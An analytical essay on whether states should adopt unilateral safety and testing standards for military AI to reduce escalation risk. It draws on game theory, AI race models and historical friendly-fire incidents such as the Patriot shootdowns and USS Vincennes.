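# Unilateral Safety and Testing Standards for Military AI and the Risk of Escalation

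## What a unilateral military AI standard is and how accidents escalate

A unilateral military AI standard is a rule on the safety and testing of military AI that a state adopts for its own forces, without an agreement with any other state. Military AI includes autonomous weapons, uncrewed vehicles, systems that warn of attack and software that advises commanders. Such a standard might forbid a navy from deploying an armed robot boat until engineers have tested it in rough seas and among fishing fleets. The standard is meant partly to protect the state's own side, since a faulty weapon can kill the people it is supposed to defend or fight alongside. It is also meant to prevent escalation, since a weapon that malfunctions near another state's forces could start a war or widen one.

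In a hypothetical case, a navy stations an armed uncrewed vessel beside an oil terminal, in a strait that two states both claim. The vessel is an autonomous weapon system, meaning that once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. At dusk, in rain, a patrol boat from the rival state approaches at speed for a closer look. The vessel's software classifies the patrol boat as an explosive drone boat on an attack run, and the vessel opens fire, killing four sailors. The radio link to shore dropped minutes earlier, so the navy's duty officer learns of the shooting from the rival's coastguard.

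Most elements of this scenario already exist. In September 2026 a Ukrainian drone boat with a machine gun sank a Russian drone boat in the Black Sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Wins "World's First" Unmanned-Vessel Naval Battle* (2026), though a human operator controlled the gun remotely. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes a July 2026 strike in which a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented deaths of that kind in Ukraine. There are also conflicting accounts of incidents at sea. In September 2026 US forces destroyed two small Iranian boats. Washington said the boats were trying to seize an uncrewed surveillance craft, according to the Associated Press' *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats trying to steal* (2026), while Iranian state media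 called them fishing boats and reported several fishermen missing.

Suppose the developers of the vessel in the strait had run it for two months in daylight and calm water, against boats borrowed from their own navy. This was its test and evaluation, which means running a system under set conditions and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. Their engineers would also have carried out verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, and validation, which establishes that it suits its real use. If the specification called for recognising a patrol boat at two kilometres in clear weather, the vessel could pass verification and still fail validation, because real patrol boats also appear at dusk and at speed. A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions for which testers have tried and approved it. The vessel's envelope did not include rain at dusk,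 but nobody had written a rule to keep it in port in those conditions.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how machine-learning systems can match or beat people in the laboratory and then fail badly when their environment changes, especially where training data are scarce. Systems have become far more capable since 2021, but the shortage of data is harder to fix because no navy has thousands of recordings of a rival's crews behaving unusually in a crisis.

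The vessel could also have fired while working exactly as designed. A human officer can follow an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, and can use the current political mood to judge whether a patrol is attacking or only taking a look. CNAS points out that software follows its programming even where the commander would have wanted something else. So testers have to look at more than accuracy. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) recommended that analysts evaluate the escalatory potential of new systems. For the vessel, that would mean asking how a rival is likely to interpret its behaviour.

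### One shot, three kinds of escalation

The incident as described could lead to accidental escalation, in which a conflict widens because of an event that no one in command intended, such as a malfunction. The rival could mistake the deaths for the start of an attack and shell the terminal. Something like this happened in August 1940, when German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities through the following winter.

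In a second version of this scenario, the software works perfectly. The owner's admiral has ordered the vessel to fire at anything that comes within 500 metres, intending only to protect the terminal. The rival, which regards the strait as its own, takes the shooting as the first move in a plan to close it. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict widens because a rival sees a deliberate act as more threatening than it was meant to be. The standard example is the Korean War. In late 1950 Washington considered and dismissed the chance that China would intervene if UN forces pushed into North Korea. Beijing found the advance intolerable, but its attempts to signal this were too subtle. Chinese troops entered the war, and the fighting continued for more than two years.

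Escalation is deliberate when leaders knowingly widen a conflict. The owner's government might have ordered the shot to drive the rival's patrols out of the strait. Or the rival might know that the software failed and still use the deaths as grounds for seizing the terminal. An accident on one side can also lead the other to escalate deliberately.

These distinctions matter because each kind of escalation has a different remedy. Better testing reduces accidental escalation by making mistaken shots rarer. Inadvertent escalation happens when a rival misjudges what an act means, so the remedy is better information. The owner could announce, for instance, that its vessels never fire first. Deliberate escalation, in which a government intends to fire, has to be deterred, because a testing standard does nothing to prevent it.

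That night, the rival's leaders do not know whether the shot was an accident or a signal from the other side's political leaders, a question CNAS raises about such incidents. An apology does little to settle this, because a government that had ordered the shot could also blame the software. The rival's staff may be using a decision-support system, software that analyses information or recommends actions to a commander, who decides. That system may link the shooting to last week's incidents and warn of a coming attack. Meanwhile, the vessel is still out of radio contact, so its owner cannot recall it, and it may fire on the boats that come to pick up survivors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites researcher Chris Meserole's judgement, as yet untested by a real case, that an AI accident which a rival mistakes for aggression would be exceedingly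 difficult to de-escalate.

Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues in *Wars are not accidents* that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In 2024, an Iranian-backed group killed three US soldiers in a drone strike, but the United States and Iran did not go to war at the time.

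*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) replies that a crisis that ended quietly was not necessarily mild, since de-escalation may have been strong enough to offset the pressure. The paper rates the capacity for de-escalation as somewhat likely to deteriorate because AI-generated disinformation degrades the information leaders rely on in a crisis, though better tools for warning and communication could offset or reverse the decline. Lin-Greenberg is probably right that most incidents will die down, but the restraint he describes came from people who had time to exercise it, and each mistaken shot creates another situation that requires restraint. Between nuclear powers, the risk of escalation also depends heavily on whether each side trusts its second-strike forces to survive an attack and retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats that trust as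 the fundamental factor in how AI affects stability.

### The security dilemma and the pressure to cut testing short

The security dilemma partly explains why a state that wants its weapons to work would still need a rule to make itself test them. In this dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, a state arms a vessel to protect its terminal. Its rival, whose patrols now face a gun, orders armed vessels of its own, and the terminal is no safer than before. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) takes the concept from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis and adds a refinement from Charles Glaser. The refinement is that the harm comes from how the rival reacts, not from making it less secure, which may even deter it.

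With military AI, each side may react by trimming its testing to keep up, because it fears that the other will field its systems first. Scharre calls the result a "race to the bottom" on safety, and it can happen if the sides merely believe they are in an arms race. When he wrote, AI research and development made up roughly 0.7 percent of the US defence budget, which he thought far too little to count as an arms race. Spending plans have grown since. Britain alone has allocated more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks.

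Scharre's most detailed example of shortened testing is the V-22 Osprey, a US aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused the crash of April 2000, in which 19 people died. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline. The case shows that a deadline can cut testing short even in peacetime and when crews' lives are at stake, and it is reasonable to expect fear of a rival to add similar pressure. But because the case involved no rival, it is not direct evidence of a race to the bottom in AI, and such evidence remains thin.

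However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants from the US Military Academy held better-calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. It concludes that the wish to adopt AI will not necessarily lead militaries to use flawed systems, but warns that standard procedures could still instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Careful officers do not make up for an institution with poor procedures, and a standard binds the institution.

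Testing does not entirely avoid the security dilemma, because a well-tested weapon is usually more effective, and a rival may find a reliable gunboat more alarming than an unreliable one.

### How a standard differs from a declaration, a hotline and a treaty

A confidence-building measure is a step, taken alone or jointly, that makes a state's conduct more predictable to others and so lowers the risk of unintended war. The practice took shape during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963 and agreed on rules for encounters between their warships in 1972. The term entered diplomacy when 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975.

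It is debatable whether a rule that one state writes alone counts as a confidence-building measure. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, accepts that states can promote such measures unilaterally, but holds that the procedures behind them must be jointly developed and applied if they are to create trust. A secret standard fails as a confidence-building measure, however many accidents it prevents, but publishing it could make it one.

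The other instruments would each do something different about the vessel in the strait.

| Instrument | Who has to agree | Effect on the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral standard | The vessel's owner alone | Makes the mistaken shot less likely; once public, shows the rival how the owner tests |
| Joint declaration | Two or more governments, often without legal force | Commits them to a shared principle and leaves each to carry it out |
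| Incident hotline | Both governments | Lets the owner explain the shot quickly; does not prevent it |
| Arms control treaty | All parties, usually with legal force | Limits or bans such vessels on both sides |

The United States and China made a joint declaration on human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024, and agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, does not count the new channel as arms control, because it doesn't restrict either side's technology and has no means of enforcement or verification. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated hotline between the two militaries as well. He warns, in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people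 to intervene. A hotline would not help if people had no time to use it, which is an argument for preventing such incidents.

Governments disagree about how much to rely on the voluntary instruments. Puscas records that in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan has insisted that confidence-building measures complement binding rules and cannot replace them. Britain argued in 2023 that a binding instrument could not adequately provide risk mitigation and confidence-building. Türkiye wants to prioritize confidence-building measures and proceed step by step.

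### Where the idea came from

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive issued that November, set rules for testing weapons with autonomous functions. It required top defence officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and allowed waivers in urgent cases. *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from the campaign group behind Stop Killer Robots, describes it as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive's stated purpose was to make failures rarer and less harmful, an aim that the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept. Reassuring rivals was not part of that purpose, and the idea came later. In 2019 an advisory board proposed ethical principles for the Pentagon's use of AI, which the department adopted in 2020 and which outside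 analysts read partly as a message to other states. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, then argued for adapting the confidence-building measures of the Cold War to military AI. In January 2021 CNAS proposed that states publicly stress the importance of testing and release details of how they test. That year the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body, also urged Washington to impress on other states that unsafe systems could cause inadvertent escalation.

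### The claim in four parts

Together, these proposals contain four claims: accidents with military AI can escalate, testing reduces such accidents, publishing the standard informs rivals, and rivals follow. A state can have reason to act even if only the first two are true, because a navy that tests thoroughly and tells nobody still reduces the danger its own vessels create.

The third part is harder, because a rival cannot see software from outside. Compliance verification, in which one state checks by inspection or other means that another does what it has declared, would settle the matter, but a unilateral standard gives nobody a right to inspect. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* notes that states may also conceal systems that perform badly, to protect their reputations. That leaves the costly signal, an act that a state would be unlikely to take if its stated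 intention were false, because the act would then cost too much. Scharre suggests that spending on test ranges and safety research could serve as one.

The fourth part, reciprocation, means that a rival responds to the first state's step by adopting a comparable restraint or standard. States share an interest in weapons that behave as expected, which gives a rival its own reason to test. But in 2021 the National Security Commission on AI expected Russia and China to field systems tested less rigorously than American ones. If that expectation proves right, the next boat to misread a patrol may belong to the rival, however carefully the owner of the vessel in the strait tests its own.

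## Deciding whether to adopt a standard alone

The owner of the vessel in the strait controls only its own testing, so it has to decide whether thorough testing is worthwhile when its rival may not do the same. The answer depends on the weapon. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a concise way to show why.

Suppose each state either tests a weapon fully before fielding it or shortens testing to field it sooner. The tables below rank the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the owner's rank first and the rival's second. The ranks are invented, and each table describes a different kind of weapon.

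### Three payoff structures

In a harmony game, testing pays whatever the rival does.

| Harmony | Rival tests | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Owner tests | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Owner cuts corners | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The owner does better by testing whatever the rival does. It gets 4 rather than 2 if the rival tests, and 3 rather than 1 if the rival cuts corners. It can therefore adopt a standard without a promise from the rival or any right to inspect the rival's weapons. CNAS similarly argues that a government that wants to keep people in control of nuclear launches for its own reasons may not need to verify that other governments do the same.

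In a stag hunt, testing benefits a state only if its rival also tests. The game is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival tests | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Owner tests | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Owner cuts corners | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here a state does best by matching its rival. If both are testing, or both are cutting corners, neither has a reason to change course alone. A state that adopts a standard alone is therefore betting that its rival will follow. If the outcome ranks were real values, adopting the standard would be worthwhile whenever the chance of the rival following was above 50 percent.

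In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cutting corners.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival tests | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Owner tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Owner cuts corners | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A state that cuts corners on testing gets a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if its rival tests, and 2 rather than 1 if its rival does not. The rival faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both tested. A state that adopts a standard alone therefore makes itself worse off and gives its rival no reason to follow. If the two states deal with each other repeatedly, both may test because each can punish the other for cheating, but this works only if they can see the cheating.

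*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives all three patterns from a single model, in which two states either race to build superintelligent AI or pause. Both prefer to pause if a catastrophe would do enough harm compared with the benefit of winning. Pausing is also more attractive when the winner would gain a smaller advantage or when it is uncertain whether anyone can build the technology at all. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. In another case, the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up. The model's thresholds do not carry over to ordinary weapons, because superintelligence is a far bigger prize and the catastrophe in the model ruins both sides, but the effects probably run in the same direction.

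### Which weapons fit which structure

Whether a state should adopt a testing standard alone depends heavily on who gets hurt when the weapon fails. If a robot truck that carries ammunition around its owner's bases fails, it will mostly hurt the owner's soldiers, and fielding it six months early would not help win battles. This is a harmony game, so the owner should test the truck whatever anyone else does. The same is true of most systems that operate among friendly troops or near the owner's towns.

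Stag hunts arise when the safety of one side's weapon depends on how the other side's weapon behaves. CNAS suggests that a state could announce that its autonomous vessels will fire only if fired upon. If both sides programmed their vessels this way, encounters would be stable. But if only one side did, its vessels might be sunk before they could return fire.

The prisoner's dilemma applies to a weapon if a short lead could decide a battle, the untested version works well enough to provide that lead, and its failures mainly harm other people. Drone swarms built for the opening hours of a war might meet these conditions. CNAS gives the historical example of submarines in the First World War. The law of the time governed how warships could stop and seize merchant vessels, and a submarine could comply only by surfacing, which exposed it to attack. Ignoring the law was safer for the crew and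 sank more ships, so the rules collapsed and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

The decision also depends on what the state would give up. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous strike drones and accelerating their development. Accepting the limit may leave the state without the drones, whereas a testing standard would delay them but improve them. A state can therefore have good reason to adopt a testing standard alone, even if it would be foolish to renounce the weapon alone.

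The same weapon can fall under different game structures at different times. In peacetime, CNAS argues, extra testing has little downside, but in wartime a delay can lead to deaths and commanders may weigh the risks differently. Leaders also act on what they think the rival is doing, whether or not they are right. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* lists several reasons why they might fear the worst about AI. One state cannot see another's software, estimates of its capability soon go out of date, and many people expect weapons that operate at machine speed to have a decisive advantage. A government with these fears may treat a harmony game as a prisoner's dilemma and skip tests that would have served it well.

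### What models of technology races find

Several researchers have built formal models of how strongly competition pushes states to cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety sets a team back by one unit of capability. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. When μ is high, capability decides the race, and cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning.

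In one version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the expected gain is εes/μ. The expected loss from the added risk of disaster if the team wins is ε/n. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, they stay at full safety.

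With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety and the risk disappears. With five teams at maximum enmity, the risk is 80 percent.

Better information about capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both. With full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader that knows a rival is close behind drops nearly all its precautions.

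Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model and apply it to military technology. They define "decisiveness" as how reliably a small lead brings victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the odds of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, which bears on how much a published standard should reveal.

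The model's main illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results openly. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and it later put speed ahead of safety. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have encouraged haste anyway.

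*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state the best chance of winning but also creates the highest risk of a disaster that harms both. The model assumes that both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

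When states can wait to deploy, a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the state that is behind has technology good enough to give it a real chance, that state gambles on deploying early, but becomes more careful if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the state is hopelessly far behind, it waits. Armstrong and colleagues find close races dangerous partly because nobody in their model can wait for a safer version. In both models, greater enmity never makes a race safer. For a navy deciding on a standard, the rival to worry about is a hostile one that is somewhat behind and already has boats that more or less work.

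All three models describe a single race for a big prize, but military AI consists of many systems, most of which are not decisive on their own, and an accident usually hurts the system's owner first. Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and their main results still held. So a state may rush a weapon even when the weapon endangers that state.

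A more serious limitation is that the models assume a trade-off between safety and performance. They show how much safety a state will give up if testing makes it weaker, but they aren't evidence that it does. For many weapons, testing makes the state stronger, at least once the weapon is in service.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent. They predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 and that a player's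 general taste for risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who fell behind also took more risks. These patterns are only suggestive, because they came from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants who were not making real military decisions. If they hold for governments, rivals are likely to copy a visible decision to cut corners on safety, and warnings about a weapon's dangers will deter them less than one might hope.

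### The cost in speed

The most common objection to acting alone is that testing takes time, and a rival that skips it will field its weapons first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses a state's security as its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a rivalry coefficient. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a state that does it alone loses security, and both sides end up doing the minimum safety work.

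The conclusion follows from a formula that leaves out accidents and counts a weapon's full capability whether or not the weapon works. In practice, a rushed programme can be slow as well as unsafe. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which the Pentagon put into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon's top acquisition official later called that decision malpractice, and the aircraft still took 25 years from initial concept to first operational deployment. According to CNAS, Germany moved money during the Second World War from proven technologies into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

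*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that lowering safety thresholds to beat China could itself put the United States at a disadvantage, because adversaries would exploit the weaknesses of poorly checked AI. The paper does not measure this effect, but the mechanism is plausible, since an attacker who knows how to make a robot boat misclassify its targets may not need to sink it.

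States have also given up some fighting power to make war less likely. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States, for its own benefit, at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

Still, the objection has force for software that changes quickly. A six-month test takes up 2.5 percent of a ship's 20-year service life. If developers replace the ship's targeting software every year, the same test takes up half the life of each version. A standard that demands a full set of trials for every update would leave a navy with permanently outdated software, and commanders would soon look for ways around it. The delay therefore depends heavily on how fast the testers can work, and a state can speed them up by paying for more test ranges and staff.

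### How much risk one side can remove

Even if testing is affordable, it may achieve little while the rival carries on as before. A simple formula, illustrated here with invented numbers, helps show how much one side can do.

Let a be the number of serious accidents per year that the owner's systems cause by themselves, b the number that the rival's systems cause, and i the number that arise when the two sides' systems meet. Let q be the chance that any one of these accidents escalates. The chance of at least one escalation in a year is then

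1 − exp(−q(a + b + i)).

The term q(a + b + i) is the average number of escalating accidents per year. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the exponential gives the chance of having none in a year, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of having at least one.

Suppose each side causes one serious accident every five years, so a = b = 0.2. Encounters between the two sides cause another every ten years, so i = 0.1, and one accident in twenty escalates, so q = 0.05. If one side adopts a standard alone, it halves its own accidents and cuts those from encounters by a quarter. If both sides adopt it, every accident rate halves.

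| Situation | a | b | i | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Owner adopts a standard alone | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 1.9% |
| Both sides adopt one | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Owner adopts one alone, then doubles its deployments | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 2.7% |

The owner can get about half the reduction in risk by acting alone that the two sides could achieve together. Over ten years, the risk falls from 22 percent to 17 percent if the owner acts alone and to 12 percent if both act.

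Critics can fairly reply that the rival's accidents remain. Even if the owner's systems never had another accident and every encounter went smoothly, the rival's systems alone would keep the risk at about 1 percent a year. The rival might also get worse. If its accident rate rose from 0.2 to 0.325, the owner's whole gain would be gone. Emery-Xu and colleagues identify a further problem in their model. When the loser's safety also affects the chance of disaster, each side has less reason to invest in its own, because the other side can spoil the result. If the two sides matter equally and enmity is at its maximum, each may choose as little as half the safety it would choose if only the winner's mattered. (They derive this for states that do not know their own capability.)

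A rival's accidents are no reason for a state to keep having its own. They limit how much the state can reduce the risk of escalation alone, and they make it valuable for the rival to adopt the standard too, though how often rivals do so is a historical question. Published test methods might also improve the rival's weapons, but that concern affects what the state should publish and doesn't weaken the case for testing.

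The formula also shows that measures other than testing can reduce the risk. If a hotline between the two navies halved q, the risk would fall to 1.2 percent with no change in either side's accident rate, the same result as both sides adopting a standard. A state with a limited budget should compare the two measures, though it can also do both.

The assumption of a steady rate is the weakest part of the example. In a crisis, navies deploy more vessels, crews behave unusually and leaders expect the worst, so accidents become more frequent and more likely to escalate. Suppose that half of the accidents happen in crises, when one in ten escalates, and the rest happen in calm periods, when none do. The yearly risk is still 2.5 percent, but a standard that prevented accidents only in calm periods would not reduce it, even if it greatly reduced the total number of accidents.

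### Safer weapons may be used more

The last row of the table illustrates a different objection, which is that a navy that trusts its robot boats will probably buy more of them and send them to more places. In the example, doubling the deployments doubles both a and i, and the risk rises to 2.7 percent, higher than before the standard existed. Deployments can grow by about 71 percent before the risk returns to its original level. The owner's accidents and the encounters added up to 0.3 a year before the standard and 0.175 after it, and 0.3 divided by 0.175 is about 1.71.

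*Safety Not Guaranteed* shows how this can happen when both sides behave rationally. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they can build if the chance of a deployment causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind holds off. Above 20 percent, the leader holds off too, and if the other state catches up, both use a version they understand better. An engineering improvement that cut the risk per deployment from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy their most dangerous systems, raising the total risk of disaster.

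The effect occurs only if the safety improvement leads states to deploy a system they would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. When enmity is high, they are more likely to have deployed it already, in which case better safety just reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major powers were holding back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. After Russia's autonomous drone strike in Ukraine in July 2026, it is harder to argue that poor safety will keep such weapons off the battlefield.

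It also matters whether the standard causes the growth. If the owner had been going to double its fleet anyway, then without a standard a would have risen to 0.4 and i to 0.2, for a yearly risk of 3.9 percent, which is higher than the 2.7 percent with the standard. Spending on uncrewed systems is rising for many reasons, and better testing seems unlikely to be the main one. A state worried about greater use can address it directly by capping the number of armed systems in a disputed area or by limiting accidents per year across the whole fleet, since a limit per vessel would let the total rise as the navy bought more vessels.

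### Whether militaries would test anyway

A sceptic might say that no special rule is needed, because an unreliable weapon is useless in battle and any competent military will test its weapons anyway. This argument has some merit. Scharre accepts that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust systems, and that military specifications often make equipment tougher than its civilian equivalent.

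But armed forces also tolerate many accidents. Scharre reports that between 2006 and 2020 more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to combat, nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the forces. CNAS judges that militaries arguably put safety second when they would otherwise fall behind a rival. Militaries that want reliable AI may also lack the means to check it. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, assessed the Pentagon's AI work at Congress's request and found that its testing was nowhere near good enough to ensure safety.

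The United States already has a general safety standard for military equipment, MIL-STD-882, which requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the rest. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI should have to meet established safety thresholds of this kind, and that developers have been replacing them with vaguer ideas of safety. They are right that a new AI standard should not become an excuse to drop the old ones. However, the old standards were designed to prevent deaths and damage from the accident itself, while escalation comes from how a rival responds to it.

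A weapon's usefulness in battle is a poor guide to its risk of causing escalation. A robot boat might stop 98 of every 100 attackers but fire on one of every 200 harmless vessels that come near. An admiral might welcome it in a war, but in a disputed strait where ten patrol and fishing boats pass every day, it would fire on one of them about every three weeks. An ordinary acquisition programme could approve this boat because its testers would mainly check whether it hits the right targets. Someone has to require them to test how it responds when a nervous patrol crew comes too close in the rain.

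## Identifying the failures that could cause escalation

Officials use a hazard list to identify situations for testers to try out, such as an encounter with a nervous patrol crew in the rain. Engineers already write one for most new weapons by asking how each part could fail and what damage would follow. A list meant to prevent escalation must also cover what the rival would see and how it would probably respond.

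An entry for the shooting in the strait might start with rain on the camera lens blurring the image, which leads to the mistaken shot. It would end with the rival's commanders shelling the oil terminal, partly because the owner's fleet happened to be exercising nearby that week. With the whole chain written out, the official can see where to break it. A lens wiper would help at the start, a compulsory radio warning in the middle and a phone call at the end.

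Five groups cover most hazards of this kind.

| Hazard | Typical cause | What the rival sees | Reaction to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | Poor sensor data, or classification rules too broad for the place | An unprovoked attack | Retaliation against the weapon or its base |
| Uncrewed vehicle behaving unexpectedly in a contested area | Lost link, software fault or mistaken command | An intrusion or an attack run | Seizing or sinking the vehicle |
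| False warning of attack | A natural event that looks like a launch, or corrupted data | Forces going on alert for no visible reason | Going on alert too, or striking first |
| Decision support that favours escalation | Training data, or the way staff word the question | A harsher response than the incident deserved | A harsher response in return |
| Two sides' systems reacting to each other | Rules that treat the other side's defensive moves as hostile | A string of hostile moves, seconds apart | Automatic fire before anyone can intervene |

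The official then has to rank the entries, and a minor fault that happens often can deserve as much attention as a rare shooting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 times a year the owner's vessels lose their radio link and drift into waters the rival patrols, and that one drift in 500 leads to an armed clash. Suppose also that a vessel fires on the wrong target once every ten years, and that one such shot in five leads to a clash. Drifting then causes an average of 0.024 clashes a year, and mistaken fire causes 0.02.

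### Misidentified targets

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air and missile defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005). The Patriot's software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, but the way it failed is relevant to any system that classifies targets.

The Tornado had no working transponder to identify it as friendly, and as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, its flight path matched the computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the AI Incident Database reproduces, said that the profile was based on missiles from all over the world and should have been much narrower, based on those Iraq was known to have. FlightGlobal reports that the battery was also working alone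 because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. Its newly trained crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

The Patriot's computer applied its rules correctly and a person approved the shot. SpaceNews reported that a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy. The task force also criticised the systems for identifying friendly aircraft and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The army could have listed this hazard years earlier, so a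 hazard list needs a named person responsible for each entry.

The batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. On those figures, two of the 11 objects they destroyed were friendly aircraft. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that commanders later barred crews from using fully automatic mode. The deaths did not widen the war because the victims' governments were on the same side as the battery. Had the Tornado belonged to a neighbouring state that already suspected American intentions, its government would have had much less reason to accept that the shooting was a mistake.

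On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which automated much of the tracking but used no machine learning, correctly recorded the airliner as climbing. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The US Navy's investigation blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The display showed altitude only as a number, so the operators had to work out for themselves whether it was rising or falling. A test of the software alone would have missed this hazard, because the crew made the error when reading the display or reporting to the captain.

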